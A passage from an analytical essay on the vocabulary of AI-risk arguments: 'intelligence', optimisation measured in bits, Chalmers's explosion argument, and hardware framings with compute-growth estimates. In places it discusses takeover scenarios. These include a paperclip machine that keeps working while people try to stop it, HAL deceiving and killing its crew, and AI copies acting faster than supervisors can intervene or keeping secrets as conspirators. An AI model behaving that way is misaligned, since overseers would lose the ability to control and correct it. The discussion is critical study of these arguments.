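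He also suggested looking at the general's grades at West Point, his skill at wargames, other generals' opinions of his tactics, and whether a meteorite had hit the enemy's command centre. These suggestions are more useful than the percentage because none of them is just another victory. "Fast" explains the cheetah's win so well because someone can time the cheetah before the race. Similarly, "intelligent" explains Lee's victories to the extent that there is evidence of his intelligence besides the victories.

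The commenter also suspected that the general might be skilled only at battles. Generalship and chess, for instance, have little knowledge in common. Alexander replied that a dog would be terrible at both, and at mathematics and cooking too, and that reading it Clausewitz's *On War* wouldn't help. Humans didn't evolve a separate faculty for submarine tactics, so he thought whatever lets them beat dogs at everything must be fairly general, and he expected the pattern to continue above the human level.

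It may not continue for every task. The commenter's example was checkers, which ends in a draw when both sides play perfectly, so a person who followed the perfect strategy could hold any superintelligence to a draw. The commenter wondered whether dealing with the world in general might be similar, with a finite list of fairly ordinary things to know. Neither of them had much evidence either way. But anyone who predicts that a machine will win because it is more intelligent should give a reason to think that the task in question, such as persuasion or weapons design, leaves room to do much better than humans.

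In *Reply to Yvain on 'The Futility of Intelligence'* (Yvain was Alexander's name on the forum), Kruel conceded that the word has "some explanatory power" but maintained that it is too vague to help anyone estimate how likely an AI is to have an advantage, or how big the advantage would be. He compared it to the word "tech" in *Star Trek* scripts. Ron Moore, a former writer on the series, recalled that the writers typed "tech" wherever a character needed to get out of trouble, and consultants supplied the jargon later. One reader objected that a vague statement can still mean something. "Your keys exist" is useless to somebody looking for their keys, but it does rule out that the keys have been destroyed.

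The narrower complaint is better than the original one. A spectator who knows two animals' top speeds can estimate how far ahead the faster one will finish. Nobody has comparable figures for how much more intelligent a machine would have to be than its opponents to overpower a government.

The word can still support a forecast when the speaker also specifies what the agent wants and knows. In *Belief in Intelligence*, on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky imagines the world chess champion Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky isn't good enough at chess to predict either player's moves, and in any given position he would guess the same move for both. He can still predict that Kasparov will win, and a vast number of possible final positions would prove him wrong. Similarly, a passenger in a strange city can't predict which way a friend will turn at each junction but can be confident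 of reaching the airport. The passenger has to know that the friend is a competent planner, knows the city and wants to get there. If the passenger didn't know where the friend wanted to go, knowing that the friend was competent would help very little in predicting where the car would end up.

### The explosion argument without intelligence

Deleting a word from a sentence is easy compared with deleting it from a whole argument. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, did this for Good's intelligence explosion. In the usual version, each machine designs a more intelligent one, which presupposes that there is such a thing as intelligence and that one can compare it between humans and machines. Chalmers replaced it with two capacities. G is one that helps to create more of itself, such as programming ability. H is one that people care about, such as some particular kind of reasoning. He needs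 three assumptions:

1. Humans can create a system with more G than they have themselves.
2. G is self-amplifying. Write G′ for the highest level of G that a system can create. Then whenever system a has more G than system b, G′(a)/G′(b) is at least as large as G(a)/G(b).
3. G loosely tracks H. For any level of H, however high, there is a level of G above which every system exceeds it.

The second and third assumptions have to hold only for systems in the line of descent that begins with humans. Suppose that humans score 100 at programming and can build a machine that scores 110. That machine has 1.1 times their programming ability, so it can build one at least 1.1 times as good as the best humans can build, with a score of at least 121. The next machine scores at least 133, and the 49th scores more than 100 times as high as humans. By the third assumption, H eventually passes any given level.

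A sceptic has to reject one of this argument's assumptions, because denying that machines are intelligent does not refute it. Each assumption needs evidence. For the first, someone has to show that machines can surpass their makers at programming in particular, which can at least be tested.

The second assumption is harder to support, because returns might diminish. If a 10 per cent improvement leads to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent and so on, the scores in the example never get much past 121. Chalmers thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious obstacle of this kind. He counters that a relatively small difference in design ability, between Alan Turing and an average person, made the difference between a computer and nothing of importance. But Turing is a famous success picked out afterwards, much like the undefeated general. Chalmers also admits that an argument of this form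 that works on one measure will almost certainly fail on another, perhaps a logarithmic one, so anyone who relies on "programming ability" has to say how they measure it.

The third assumption could fail because better programmers needn't be better scientists or strategists. *The Singularity, Again* reports a suggestion, made in a discussion with Chalmers, that human intelligence might be a disparate "bag of tricks" that won't explode. The uneven machines that Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect would also be a problem for this assumption. Chalmers calls the strength of these correlations an open question, but he weakens his requirement in two ways. The correlation has to hold only within some type of system that can keep creating systems of its own kind. And G needn't bring H directly if it brings the ability to create systems with H. For example, a machine that could write any program but couldn't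 persuade a stranger might write a program that could persuade one.

Even if all three assumptions hold, the explosion happens only if somebody or something uses these capacities. War, a shortage of resources, or governments could prevent that, and the machines themselves might be disinclined to build successors. Chalmers thinks some kind of motive is the most likely obstacle. His argument also doesn't show that an explosion would be dangerous, since H could stand for the capacity to make peace or the capacity to make weapons.

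### Uses that fail and uses that pass

The word "intelligence" fails the deletion test when the speaker has already described what the machine will do and adds "using its intelligence" to make it sound achievable. The sentence about nanotechnology fails for this reason. Good's claim that a more intelligent machine will design better machines passes, because deleting "more intelligent" removes the only reason to believe it. In his version, Chalmers gives that reason in terms people can check. "Lee won because he was intelligent" also passes if the speaker has evidence of Lee's intelligence besides his victories. So does a forecast that the cleverer chess player will win, because everybody knows what chess players are trying to do.

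"The AI will defeat us because it is superintelligent" is a harder case. It passes the deletion test, since removing "because it is superintelligent" leaves only a prediction. But it fails the magic test if the speaker defines intelligence circularly, as the ability to get whatever one wants, since "magical" would then work just as well. To pass both tests, the speaker has to say what the AI is better at than the people trying to stop it, and how anyone could find that out before it wins.

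## "Really powerful optimization process" and optimisation measured in bits

Yudkowsky was unhappy with the vocabulary years before Kruel rewrote his essay on emergence. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he set out what he thought a benevolent superintelligence should do. In a "misleading terminology alert" near the top, he explained that he would keep writing "Artificial Intelligence" and "superintelligence", though "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate. He used "Friendly" to mean good for humanity. An optimisation process is anything that reliably pushes the world towards outcomes that rank high by some criterion, whether or not it has a mind.

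The idea came partly from a science-fiction story Yudkowsky was trying to write. He recalls in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) that he used to picture AIs as improved humans, and that working on the story finally changed this. The story involved something like an "Outcome Pump", a physical effect acting across time that brings about a particular result without thinking or evolving. Natural selection is a real process that also works without a mind, and it produced eyes and wings. An engineer, natural selection and the Outcome Pump have little in common except that each makes an otherwise unlikely result likely.

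This gives a speaker an answer to Slepnev's listener, who wouldn't call the paperclip machine intelligent. In *Optimization* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that the notion of a powerful optimisation process is enough to discuss whether an AI could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale. If an AI is mechanical and therefore "not really intelligent", but its outputs hack into the internet, build molecular machinery and wipe out humanity, then "you are still dead", he wrote. An AI that can barely steer the future can't do much harm or good.

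In the first version of LessWrong's wiki entry *Really Powerful Optimization Process*, Davis warned that "artificial intelligence" can have anthropomorphic connotations. Davis wrote that an AI without humanlike traits or feelings "isn't a successor-species to humanity, or a God to rule us all" but "simply a very powerful device". So the phrase had to avoid implying that AIs are people, have feelings, or are humanity's heirs. That last idea matters because someone who thinks of AI as humanity's child might accept being replaced by it, while hardly anyone would accept being replaced by a device for making paperclips.

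The current entry, by Davis, Grognor and greenrd, no longer mentions the successor species or the God. It says only that an AI without humanlike traits or feelings "could theoretically still be a very powerful device". The edit corrected the old wording, which sounded like a reassurance, because lacking feelings doesn't make a system *simply* a device. The new wording makes the more defensible point that a system can be powerful without having a mind. But newcomers no longer learn which misunderstandings "really powerful optimization process" was meant to prevent. The entry also still uses the word "device", which can mislead because most devices have an owner and an off switch.

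### Counting bits

By itself the new name is no better protected against Kruel's complaint than the old one. "It will win because it is a really powerful optimisation process" explains nothing until somebody says how powerful, and at what. Yudkowsky proposed a way to put a number on it in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It requires a ranking of the possible outcomes, from the process's own point of view, and some way of counting them. Take the outcome that the process actually reached, count all the outcomes that are at least as good, and divide by the total. The optimisation power is then

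bits = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one reached ÷ all possible outcomes).

Suppose a fan blade has 1,048,576 (2²⁰) possible designs, and a program picks the best. Only 1 in 2²⁰ designs is that good, so the program has exerted 20 bits of optimisation. If it had picked the second best, two designs would have been at least as good, and the score would have been 19 bits. Picking the worst design in the top half scores 1 bit. Each extra bit halves the share of designs that are at least as good as the one picked.

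A Rubik's cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions, of which one is solved. The base-two logarithm of that number is about 65, so solving a thoroughly scrambled cube takes about 65 bits of optimisation. A machine that tried a billion random positions per second would need nearly 1,400 years on average to find the solved one, while a person who knows the method needs a minute or two.

The number depends only on the outcome, so we can apply it equally to a person, a program or natural selection without deciding whether any of them thinks. It also measures how surprising the outcome would be if nothing had been steering towards it.

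Yudkowsky's rule is that describing a process as an optimiser should improve prediction. Knowing the process's goal, and how good it is at achieving it, should let an observer predict more than it takes to describe the goal. Without this rule, anything could be called a powerful optimiser. Any exact sequence of 30 coin flips has a chance of about one in a billion, so one could claim that some process aimed for that sequence and achieved it with 30 bits of optimisation power. That goal fails the test because it takes as long to describe as the result. A coin that always lands heads fails because "it always lands heads" predicts just as well without mentioning goals. The chess computer Deep Blue passes for the same reason as Kasparov, since its victory was easier to predict than its moves.

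Yudkowsky admits that nobody can calculate the exact number of bits for most real problems, and treats it as an ideal that rougher measures approximate. That is a fair defence of the concept, but it leaves "how many bits would it take to overpower a government?" no more answerable than "how much intelligence would it take?"

### Efficiency and breadth

Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", in a post of that name, so he didn't think bits of optimisation were enough on their own. A summary of *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* describes efficiency as optimisation power divided by the resources needed, or by the amount of earlier optimisation that went into building the system. Natural selection has made butterflies, which no engineer can, but it needed billions of years and a planet's worth of organisms. "Cross-domain" means breadth. In a passage that Keenan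 (2008) quotes, bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither does the other's work, while a human can watch a beaver and then build a dam. A robot that solves only Rubik's cubes gets its 65 bits every time but fails the cross-domain requirement.

The economist Robin Hanson objected that dividing bits by computing made little sense, and Yudkowsky conceded in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) that it was "handwaving". He imagined one mind that gets 40 bits out of a trillion computing operations and another that gets 80 bits out of two trillion. Both score 40 bits per trillion, but he suspected that the 80-bit mind was better designed. Hitting an 80-bit target by random guessing takes 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) times as many guesses as hitting a 40-bit target, yet the 80-bit mind used only twice as much computing.

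Bits per second doesn't work as a measure of intelligence either. Richard Kennaway, commenting under MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power*, pointed out that this rate rises with clock speed, but running a desk calculator a billion times faster wouldn't make it intelligent. Yudkowsky was willing to accept a partial ordering, in which one system ranks above another if it does better with the same resources, and some pairs can't be ranked. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reach a similar conclusion from the opposite direction.

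Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 formal measure accounts for breadth by adding up the total reward that an agent can expect in every environment a computer program could generate, with simpler environments given more weight. An environment whose shortest program is *k* bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ᵏ, so one with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program. The puzzle robot would score badly because nearly all the weight is on environments other than its puzzle. No computer can work out the total exactly, and Hibbard (2008) proved that the measure is biased unless one restricts the choice of universal Turing machine, which is roughly the choice of programming language. For example, a chess player would score very highly if the language allowed chess to be written as a very short program. Because the environment also supplies the rewards in Legg and Hutter's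 set-up, a high score shows that an agent would be good at pursuing a wide range of goals, but not which goals, if any, it would pursue in the world.

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defines optimisation without using reward or counting bits. Roughly, a system is optimising if it tends to move from a wide range of starting states into a small set of target states, and keeps doing so when disturbed. A ball in a bowl qualifies in a small way, because it rolls back to the bottom after a push. The definition suggests a test that anyone can understand, which is to disturb the system and see whether it still reaches the target states. It also comes closer to what worries people about the paperclip machine, that it would keep making paperclips while they tried to stop it.

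None of these proposals has become the standard. In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, mattmacdermott (2023) compared optimisation to information before Claude Shannon turned that vague notion into a quantity, and asked whether somebody could do the same for optimisation.

### What the number leaves out

A score in bits depends on choices somebody has to make beforehand. Suppose the person with the Rubik's cube only cares about completing the white face. About one position in 45 million has a complete white face, so by that ranking a fully solved cube scores about 25 bits instead of 65.

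Changing the baseline can make an even bigger difference. If a child solves a cube that is one quarter-turn from solved, the result is still one position out of 4.3 × 10¹⁹, which is worth 65 bits by the original count. But the child had only twelve possible quarter-turns, one of which was right, so solving the cube took less than 4 bits when measured against a random turn. Both figures are correct. People can at least agree on what a cube's possible positions are, but there is no natural way to count the possible futures of a country's power grid. A commenter under *[SEQ RERUN] Optimization* added that counting physical states makes refrigerators and oil refineries powerful optimisers, since they force vast numbers of molecules into unusual arrangements.

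The number also doesn't track difficulty very well. Toby, a commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power*, compared two ways of writing ten million binary digits, one where every digit must be the same and one where the digits must form a music file that sounds nice. Only two sequences meet the first requirement, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits. Many more sequences make a pleasant song, so the song counts as fewer bits, even though composing is hard and a few lines of code can repeat one digit. Yudkowsky replied that the repeated digits only look easy to someone who has already seen the pattern. For a machine that guessed at random and learned only whether each guess was right, they would be harder than the song. That is true, but it makes bits a measure of how hard a problem would be for a blind guesser, which is not the kind of system people fear.

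For anyone worried about catastrophe, the formula's most awkward omission is how much an outcome matters. Another commenter imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not come up heads the next time somebody flips it. The AI vaporises the coin, then builds a Dyson sphere, a shell of machinery around a star, to power an endless search of the universe in case the coin has somehow survived. Since a coin has an even chance of not coming up heads anyway, taking apart a solar system to prevent it counts as about 1 bit, the same as picking a fan blade from the top half. The formula counts outcomes by the AI's ranking, which doesn't reflect what the AI destroys along the way, and that destruction is what the risk argument is about.

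An AI with a high score can also be harmless. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) describes an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better, and calls it "not one to fear". One reply was that this is a virtue of the measure, because it shows that little improvement is possible in that direction. Extra ability is worth little when, as in checkers, there is little left to gain. If half of all plans already have a 99 per cent chance of success, one bit is enough to find such a plan, and another hundred bits can add at most one percentage point.

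### The 2012 argument over the phrase

LessWrong commenters argued in 2012 over whether "really powerful optimization process" was a better term than "AI". One complained that the phrase assumes its conclusion, and compared proposing it to answering whether the Moon is made of Gouda by suggesting that everybody call it the "Giant Heavenly Gouda Ball". An outsider might well see the new name as a sneaky way of shifting the burden of proof.

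One commenter replied that introducing a notion doesn't assume any conclusion. Another conceded that putting forward a concept without enough evidence comes close to assuming the conclusion, but found it odd to hold this against the new phrase and not against "artificial intelligence". If people take "intelligence" to mean something humanlike, "powerful artificial intelligence" is the narrower claim, because a powerful optimisation process may or may not be humanlike. Another participant had started saying "optimiser" after noticing that many things they wanted to say about intelligences were true of optimisers in general. That is a good reason to use the broader word, just as a biologist would say "mammals" instead of "dogs" when a claim is true of mammals in general.

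Dmytry, who had earlier called it anthropomorphic to suppose that the machine would care about the real world, also objected that "optimiser" suggested blind trial and error, like a program that improves an aircraft wing by simulating airflow a huge number of times. Such a program never touches a real wing. To improve real wings without a huge number of real crashes, a system has to build a model of the world, search within the model and act on the result. Dmytry argued that people who say "optimiser" can go from talking about the first kind of system to talking about the second without noticing that the second needs these extra abilities. The other person in the exchange had never heard the word that way, and thought it good to know that some listeners do.

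Dmytry also thought that "optimal" is a positive word, so "optimisation process" sounds productive and purposeful. This is a fair point about ordinary English, in which people optimise their diets or commutes to make them better. In the technical sense a process can optimise for misery, but a newcomer will probably think of the ordinary sense first.

Dmytry argued that a thermostat with a strong heater and cooler controls a room's temperature very powerfully, yet nobody would call it intelligent. Defenders of "really powerful optimization process" can accept this, because they never claimed that every optimiser is intelligent. They can also say that the thermostat is a weak optimiser. If the temperature could otherwise have been anywhere in a 64-degree range, with every degree equally likely, keeping it within one chosen degree is worth 6 bits, however powerful the heater. But the score depends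 on how one counts. A commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* noticed that a machine scores 3 bits for solving an eight-position puzzle once and 6 bits for solving it twice. By the same arithmetic, if the temperature would otherwise vary independently from hour to hour, a day of hourly successes gives the thermostat 144 bits, more than the score for solving two Rubik's cubes. The thermostat lacks breadth, which the phrase doesn't mention.

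Dmytry's best objection was that talk of optimisation processes leads people to describe AI by a kind of goal that many harmless systems wouldn't have. The other participant, asking which label Dmytry would prefer, had spoken of a process that changes its environment to achieve a predetermined result. Dmytry took this for a definition of intelligence, though the participant hadn't meant it as one. Dmytry argued that such descriptions fit the frightening AI perfectly but leave out many harmless systems that people might actually build, such as one that solves problems inside a simulation or one that also aims to leave the world as it would have been anyway. A cleverer version of the latter might change its surroundings less than a stupider one, because it could find solutions with fewer side effects. Dmytry suggested calling the whole class "scary AI" and agreeing that it is scary by definition.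 The reply was that "optimiser" also covers things that aren't scary, such as natural selection.

Both sides had a point, but about different steps of the risk argument. The word "intelligence" lets a speaker skip the step from being able to do things to pursuing outcomes. "Optimisation process" is an improvement because it makes that step visible to the listener, but the speaker still has to give a reason to think that the systems people build will pursue outcomes.

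### Turner and the replies

Twelve years later, the alignment researcher Alex Turner made a broader complaint in *Dreams of AI alignment* (2024), applying McDermott's warning about wishful names to safety researchers. The terms he found suspect include "reward", "agents", "power-seeking", "optimal", "outer optimizer" and "optimization pressure". Turner estimated that he had lost about 3,000 hours to such "word games", and thought that much of the case for accidental catastrophe rests on them.

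"Optimisation" is especially ambiguous because developers also use the word for training, in which a procedure repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a neural network to improve its score. In that sense, an optimisation process produces every modern AI system. This doesn't imply that the resulting system is itself an optimisation process, let alone that it is trying to get the score. Turner objects to the same confusion over the word "objective", which can mean either the score used in training or whatever controls the finished system's choices.

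Some replies accepted the complaint about words but not the conclusion about risk. One commenter claimed that an argument by Ajeya Cotra that relies on the word "reward" would stand just as well with "thing that resulted in reinforcement" in its place. This is the right kind of test, but Turner disagreed about the result. He thought that without the word it would be harder to justify singling out particular long-term goals. Another commenter wanted people to police arguments instead of language. He uses "expectation" to mean a weighted average, and he didn't want to add a disclaimer every time to prove that he wasn't imagining a machine with an inner life. Turner answered that he usually objects to a word only after talking to people and finding mistakes in their reasoning that match it.

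Another commenter wanted people to avoid the word "optimize" and describe the feedback loop instead: what its steps are, when it operates, what else it affects, and whether it has the same effect each time. Yet another found long definitions hard to follow and recommended asking for a typical example. Somebody who says that "unbounded optimization wants to take over the world" might, when asked for an example, describe a powerful AI that wants to make as many left shoes as possible and therefore turns every available resource into shoes. A sceptic can then ask whether anything like current AI would want things in that way. Asking for an example seems much the better technique for talking to newcomers, since nearly everyone can discuss a concrete case.

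Late in the discussion, Turner separated two claims that the term "goal-directed optimizer" conflates. He believes that people will eventually have AIs that act autonomously to achieve certain tasks, but he doesn't believe those AIs will have the inner structure that classic theories of alignment describe, in which everything serves a single overall goal. His opponent replied that competition may push developers towards such systems anyway, and that a larger system of people and AIs could behave like an optimiser even if no AI in it did. By late 2026, AI agents routinely carry out long tasks on their own, so the first claim has already come true. The second remains in dispute, and someone who says "optimisation process" should make clear which claim they mean.

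A later proposal on LessWrong, "outcome influencing system", tries to avoid these problems by being broader. It covers any system that has preferences and uses its capabilities to influence the world in line with them. This includes companies and governments as well as machines, so that one can discuss a dangerous AI and the organisation building it in the same terms. The proposal divides capabilities into skills, knowledge and access to resources. Listing resources separately also resolves a problem case for the bits measure, in which a village idiot learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account and thereby gains more optimisation power than Einstein. In the new terms, he has gained knowledge and money, but his skills have not changed.

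The definition is so broad that it includes bottle caps. A cap keeps water in a bottle but can't screw itself back on, so most people would say that somebody optimised it and that it optimises nothing. The proposer still counts it as an outcome influencing system, with very fragile capabilities, and admits to finding the generality a little frustrating. The breadth is partly justified, because a well-made object can be dangerous without pursuing anything. But the definition requires the cap to have preferences, and a listener who wouldn't call a paperclip machine intelligent is unlikely to agree that a bottle cap has any.

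## Describing superhuman AI as a hardware upgrade

A speaker can describe superhuman AI in terms of hardware rather than preferences, as the same thinking that people do, run faster, with more memory and in many copies. Someone who doubts that machines can be intelligent has no reason to doubt their speed. The idea is already common in the news. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, report the view of technology leaders that whoever has the most computing power will build the most advanced AI, much as the car with the biggest engine wins a race.

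The claim "A superintelligent AI could design weapons that no army could resist" can be restated in hardware terms as "Ten thousand copies of a good weapons engineer, each working at 50 times human speed and remembering everything it reads, could design weapons that no army could resist." Most people know roughly what an engineer does, so the listener can ask useful questions, such as whether weapons projects are limited mainly by how much thinking engineers can do.

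### Faster, more numerous or better

Bostrom's book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. At 50 times human speed, waiting one minute for a colleague's answer would feel like waiting 50 minutes. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and is best at tasks that divide into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice, just as humans can do work that other animals can't, but it needn't be faster at what humans already do. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide to the book's chapter on these forms written for an online reading group in 2014, compares them to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, and baking better cakes.

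"The same thinking, run faster and in many copies" covers the first two forms but not the third. "More memory" falls in between, since a scientist who could keep a million pages in mind at once might notice connections that nobody else could.

Bostrom thinks each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others, because fast minds could do the research needed to build better ones. The hardware description might therefore be accurate when such systems first appear but wrong a few years later.

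"Hardware" isn't quite the right word either, because some of a machine's advantages come from software. Bostrom's hardware advantages include components ten million times faster than neurons, though a machine wouldn't necessarily think ten million times faster, because it may need many more steps than a brain to reach the same thought. He lists copying under software, along with easy editing and shared memories. People can copy a program because it is a file, though chips limit how many copies can run at once.

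### "Super-equipped intelligence"

Bernard Jennings thinks the hardware description is complete. He argues that researchers who talk about superintelligence mistake the ability to do more with better equipment for a kind of thinking that humans couldn't manage even with unlimited time. In his view, the advantages they cite, such as processing speed, computing scale and programs that improve themselves, are evidence only of better equipment. He would call such systems "super-equipped intelligence", meaning that they have the same cognitive architecture as existing minds but more resources and faster execution. He compares them to a dragster, which is much faster than a bicycle but is also wheeled transport.

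He is right that silicon's speed alone can't show that machines will have thoughts beyond human reach, but he also claims that no such thoughts exist. In his theory, intelligence is the capacity to resolve incoherence under constraint, which roughly means making something usable out of incomplete information, limited resources and conflicting demands. He names three types of constraint (resource, informational and structural) and four ways of resolving them (reallocation, reinterpretation, restructuring and reorganisation). From these he derives exactly eight modes of thought. He holds that once a mind has tuned all eight as well as possible, more computing power only lets it do the same things faster and more widely.

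Three types and four ways make twelve combinations, so getting eight depends on ruling some out or merging them, and someone who merged them differently could get another number. The bigger problem is that a complete list of basic operations doesn't imply a limit on what can be done with them. Chess has a fixed set of six kinds of pieces, and a beginner chooses from the same legal moves as Kasparov, but we can't infer from this how much better than Kasparov anyone could play. Engineers can build any digital circuit out of one simple component, the NAND gate, so even a list with a single entry can be enough for everything from a doorbell to GPT-6.2 Astra.

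Jennings could reply that he allows for such differences and calls them calibration. His theory would then imply that a ceiling exists but not how high it is, and humans may be nowhere near it. A dog also has to cope with incomplete information, limited resources and conflicting demands, so the theory presumably gives dogs the same eight modes as people. Running a dog's brain 50 times faster would speed up its thinking but would not give it human abilities. If dogs and humans differ only in calibration and equipment, then an AI that far above humans would be enough for everything Bostrom worries about.

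Jennings considers the objection that he may have missed a ninth mode. He replies that the burden of proof is on those who believe in one, and that he can't conceive of what it would be. His second point is weak, since a human who lacked some way of thinking would probably be unable to conceive of it. Another objection is that a large enough difference in speed can become a difference in kind, as when water turns into steam. He answers that steam shows new behaviour but obeys the same physics. That is true, but new behaviour can be dangerous without breaking any laws of physics, as when a boiler explodes. He himself grants that systems working on a much larger scale might do things that are impossible on a smaller one, such as exploring possibilities that no biological mind could get through.

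With that concession, much of his dispute with Bostrom becomes verbal in Chalmers's sense. Both expect machines that can do intellectual work no human could do in practice, but they disagree about whether to call that work a different kind of thinking.

He also argues against incomprehensible machines on the grounds that an expert can explain anything to a motivated learner who has enough time. If nobody could explain a result to humans even in principle, he would call it noise instead of intelligence. Perhaps so, but an opponent doesn't get unlimited time, and a chess player who understands all of Kasparov's moves a week later has still lost the game.

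### Ten thousand copies at 50 times human speed

The hardware description does make it possible to estimate how much work an AI could do. Suppose a program can do an engineer's work at 50 times human speed, and a company runs 10,000 copies. Each copy does 50 years of work in a year, so together they do 500,000 worker-years. This assumes that each copy runs only for the length of a full-time job, about 40 hours a week. Copies that ran all 168 hours would do 4.2 times as much, or 2.1 million worker-years.

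That much work doesn't produce a proportional amount of progress. Imagine a project that would take human engineers ten years, two of which they would spend waiting for physical experiments, because metal takes time to corrode and cells take time to grow. At 50 times human speed, the other eight years shrink to about two months. The waiting still takes two years. The project is finished in 2.16 years instead of ten, which is only about 4.6 times faster. If *w* is the share of a project that nobody can hurry, and the rest goes *s* times faster, then

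overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (*w* + (1 − *w*) ÷ *s*).

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If a fifth of the project's time is spent waiting, even infinitely fast thinking makes the whole project at most five times faster. If only a hundredth is spent waiting, the same 50-fold speed-up in thinking makes the project about 34 times faster. So anyone predicting what fast machines could do needs to know how much of the task is waiting. Breaking into a computer network involves very little waiting, while building a weapons factory involves a lot.

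The phrase "the same thinking, run faster" leaves out improvements that come from better thinking. If the copies devised experiments that gave the same answers in half the time, the project would take 1.16 years, which is 8.6 times faster than the human team. The copies could not finish that quickly with the original experiments, however fast they thought.

Adding copies also has limits. With enough laboratories, copies could run separate experiments at the same time, but not a series in which each experiment depends on the result of the last. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately finish only a little sooner than one would. Identical copies might do even worse because they would tend to look in the same places.

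A commenter under the guide doubted that adding minds helps much. The commenter argued that the world may have 1,000 or 10,000 times as many trained composers as it did in the eighteenth century, but it doesn't have a thousand Mozarts. By the commenter's count, the number of significant scientific advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The commenter blamed organisation, since scientists can't read or even notice most of what others discover. A physicist who had worked on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, thought instead that the problems had become harder. The first graphene experiment was fairly simple and won a Nobel Prize, but each one the physicist did afterwards was much more complicated than the last.

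The two explanations have different implications for AI. Copies that share memories might avoid much of the trouble with organisation, but they would still face the harder problems, and sooner. The commenter's figures don't settle which explanation is right. They count advances that people recognised as significant, and the commenter also argued that a scientific field has limited attention, so the count may partly measure fame.

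### How fast the hardware is growing

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated in November) estimates that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mention some signs of further slowing since 2024, but these aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

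Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, while computing capacity rose 2.6-fold. Both figures count all the chips sold to date. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the estimate, gives a 90 per cent range of 4.2 to 5.1 for the 4.6-fold figure.

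The two numbers differ because an agent has to keep a long record of its task available as it works. The estimate assumes a record of 262,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and each request adds about 1,000 more. A chip's memory and the speed at which it moves data therefore matter, as well as its arithmetic speed. By this measure, Nvidia's GB300 chip can do eight times as much as the older H200, though its advantage in peak arithmetic speed is much smaller.

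The 4.6-fold figure measures how many requests the chips could serve at once, so it supports "many copies" more than "run faster". It is also a theoretical capacity. When Epoch AI checked it using the model Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved about half the calculated output. Epoch AI expects growth to slow, partly because the next generation of Nvidia chips should improve on the GB300 only about 2.2-fold.

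In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) use projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, a scarce component, to estimate that the chips produced from 2025 through 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models. Working without a break, these agents would put in as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. With a model that needs less computing power, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents.

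Ten thousand copies looks modest beside these numbers. But Li and Bye count only hours, and warn that the quality of the work varies. An agent that repeats the same mistake all night adds as many hours as one that solves the problem. Delays in building data centres could also keep many of the chips idle.

Better chips are only part of why AI has improved. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that since about April 2024, the best score on an index combining many benchmarks has risen almost twice as fast as before. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with companies' growing use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Meanwhile, the growth of new computing capacity had slowed, and the computing used to train leading language models kept to a trend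 of about fivefold growth a year, so chip sales alone would not have led anyone to predict the acceleration. The timing doesn't prove that new methods caused it, and reasoning models use extra computing for each answer, so the new methods are partly a new way to use hardware.

Better software can also reduce the need for more chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* forecasts that efficiency gains will let smaller, cheaper models quickly match today's best ones. People who think of AI progress as a hardware upgrade may miss this and conclude that limiting the chip supply would be enough to stop that progress.

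### Familiar faults at great speed

Jennings doesn't think super-equipped AI is safe. He sums up the danger as familiar dysfunction × scale × speed, and illustrates it with HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL has orders to make the mission succeed while hiding its purpose from the crew, and resolves the conflict by killing them. It needs only control of the life support to do this, not superhuman insight. A person with the same fault would usually have less authority and act more slowly, so other people could step in. A machine working at 50 times human speed could do 400 hours of work, or ten working weeks, while its supervisors slept for eight hours.

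The formula makes clear that a system can be dangerous without being a genius. But "dysfunction" poorly describes Slepnev's paperclip machine, which works perfectly and has a terrible goal. Jennings could count this as dysfunction because the machine's behaviour doesn't match what its makers intended. The formula would then cover the case, but the speaker would still have to explain why such a mismatch is likely.

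Calling the thinking "familiar" is also an assumption. People know a lot about greed, panic and vanity, but a machine that can mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle may have faults that no human has. Talking about "the same thinking" encourages listeners to overlook this and imagine 10,000 human engineers, some of whom would resign rather than build the weapon, or would warn a newspaper about it. Copies of one program might all refuse or all go along. Bostrom counts copies' ability to share the same goals as an advantage of digital minds, one that would make them much better than human conspirators at keeping a secret.

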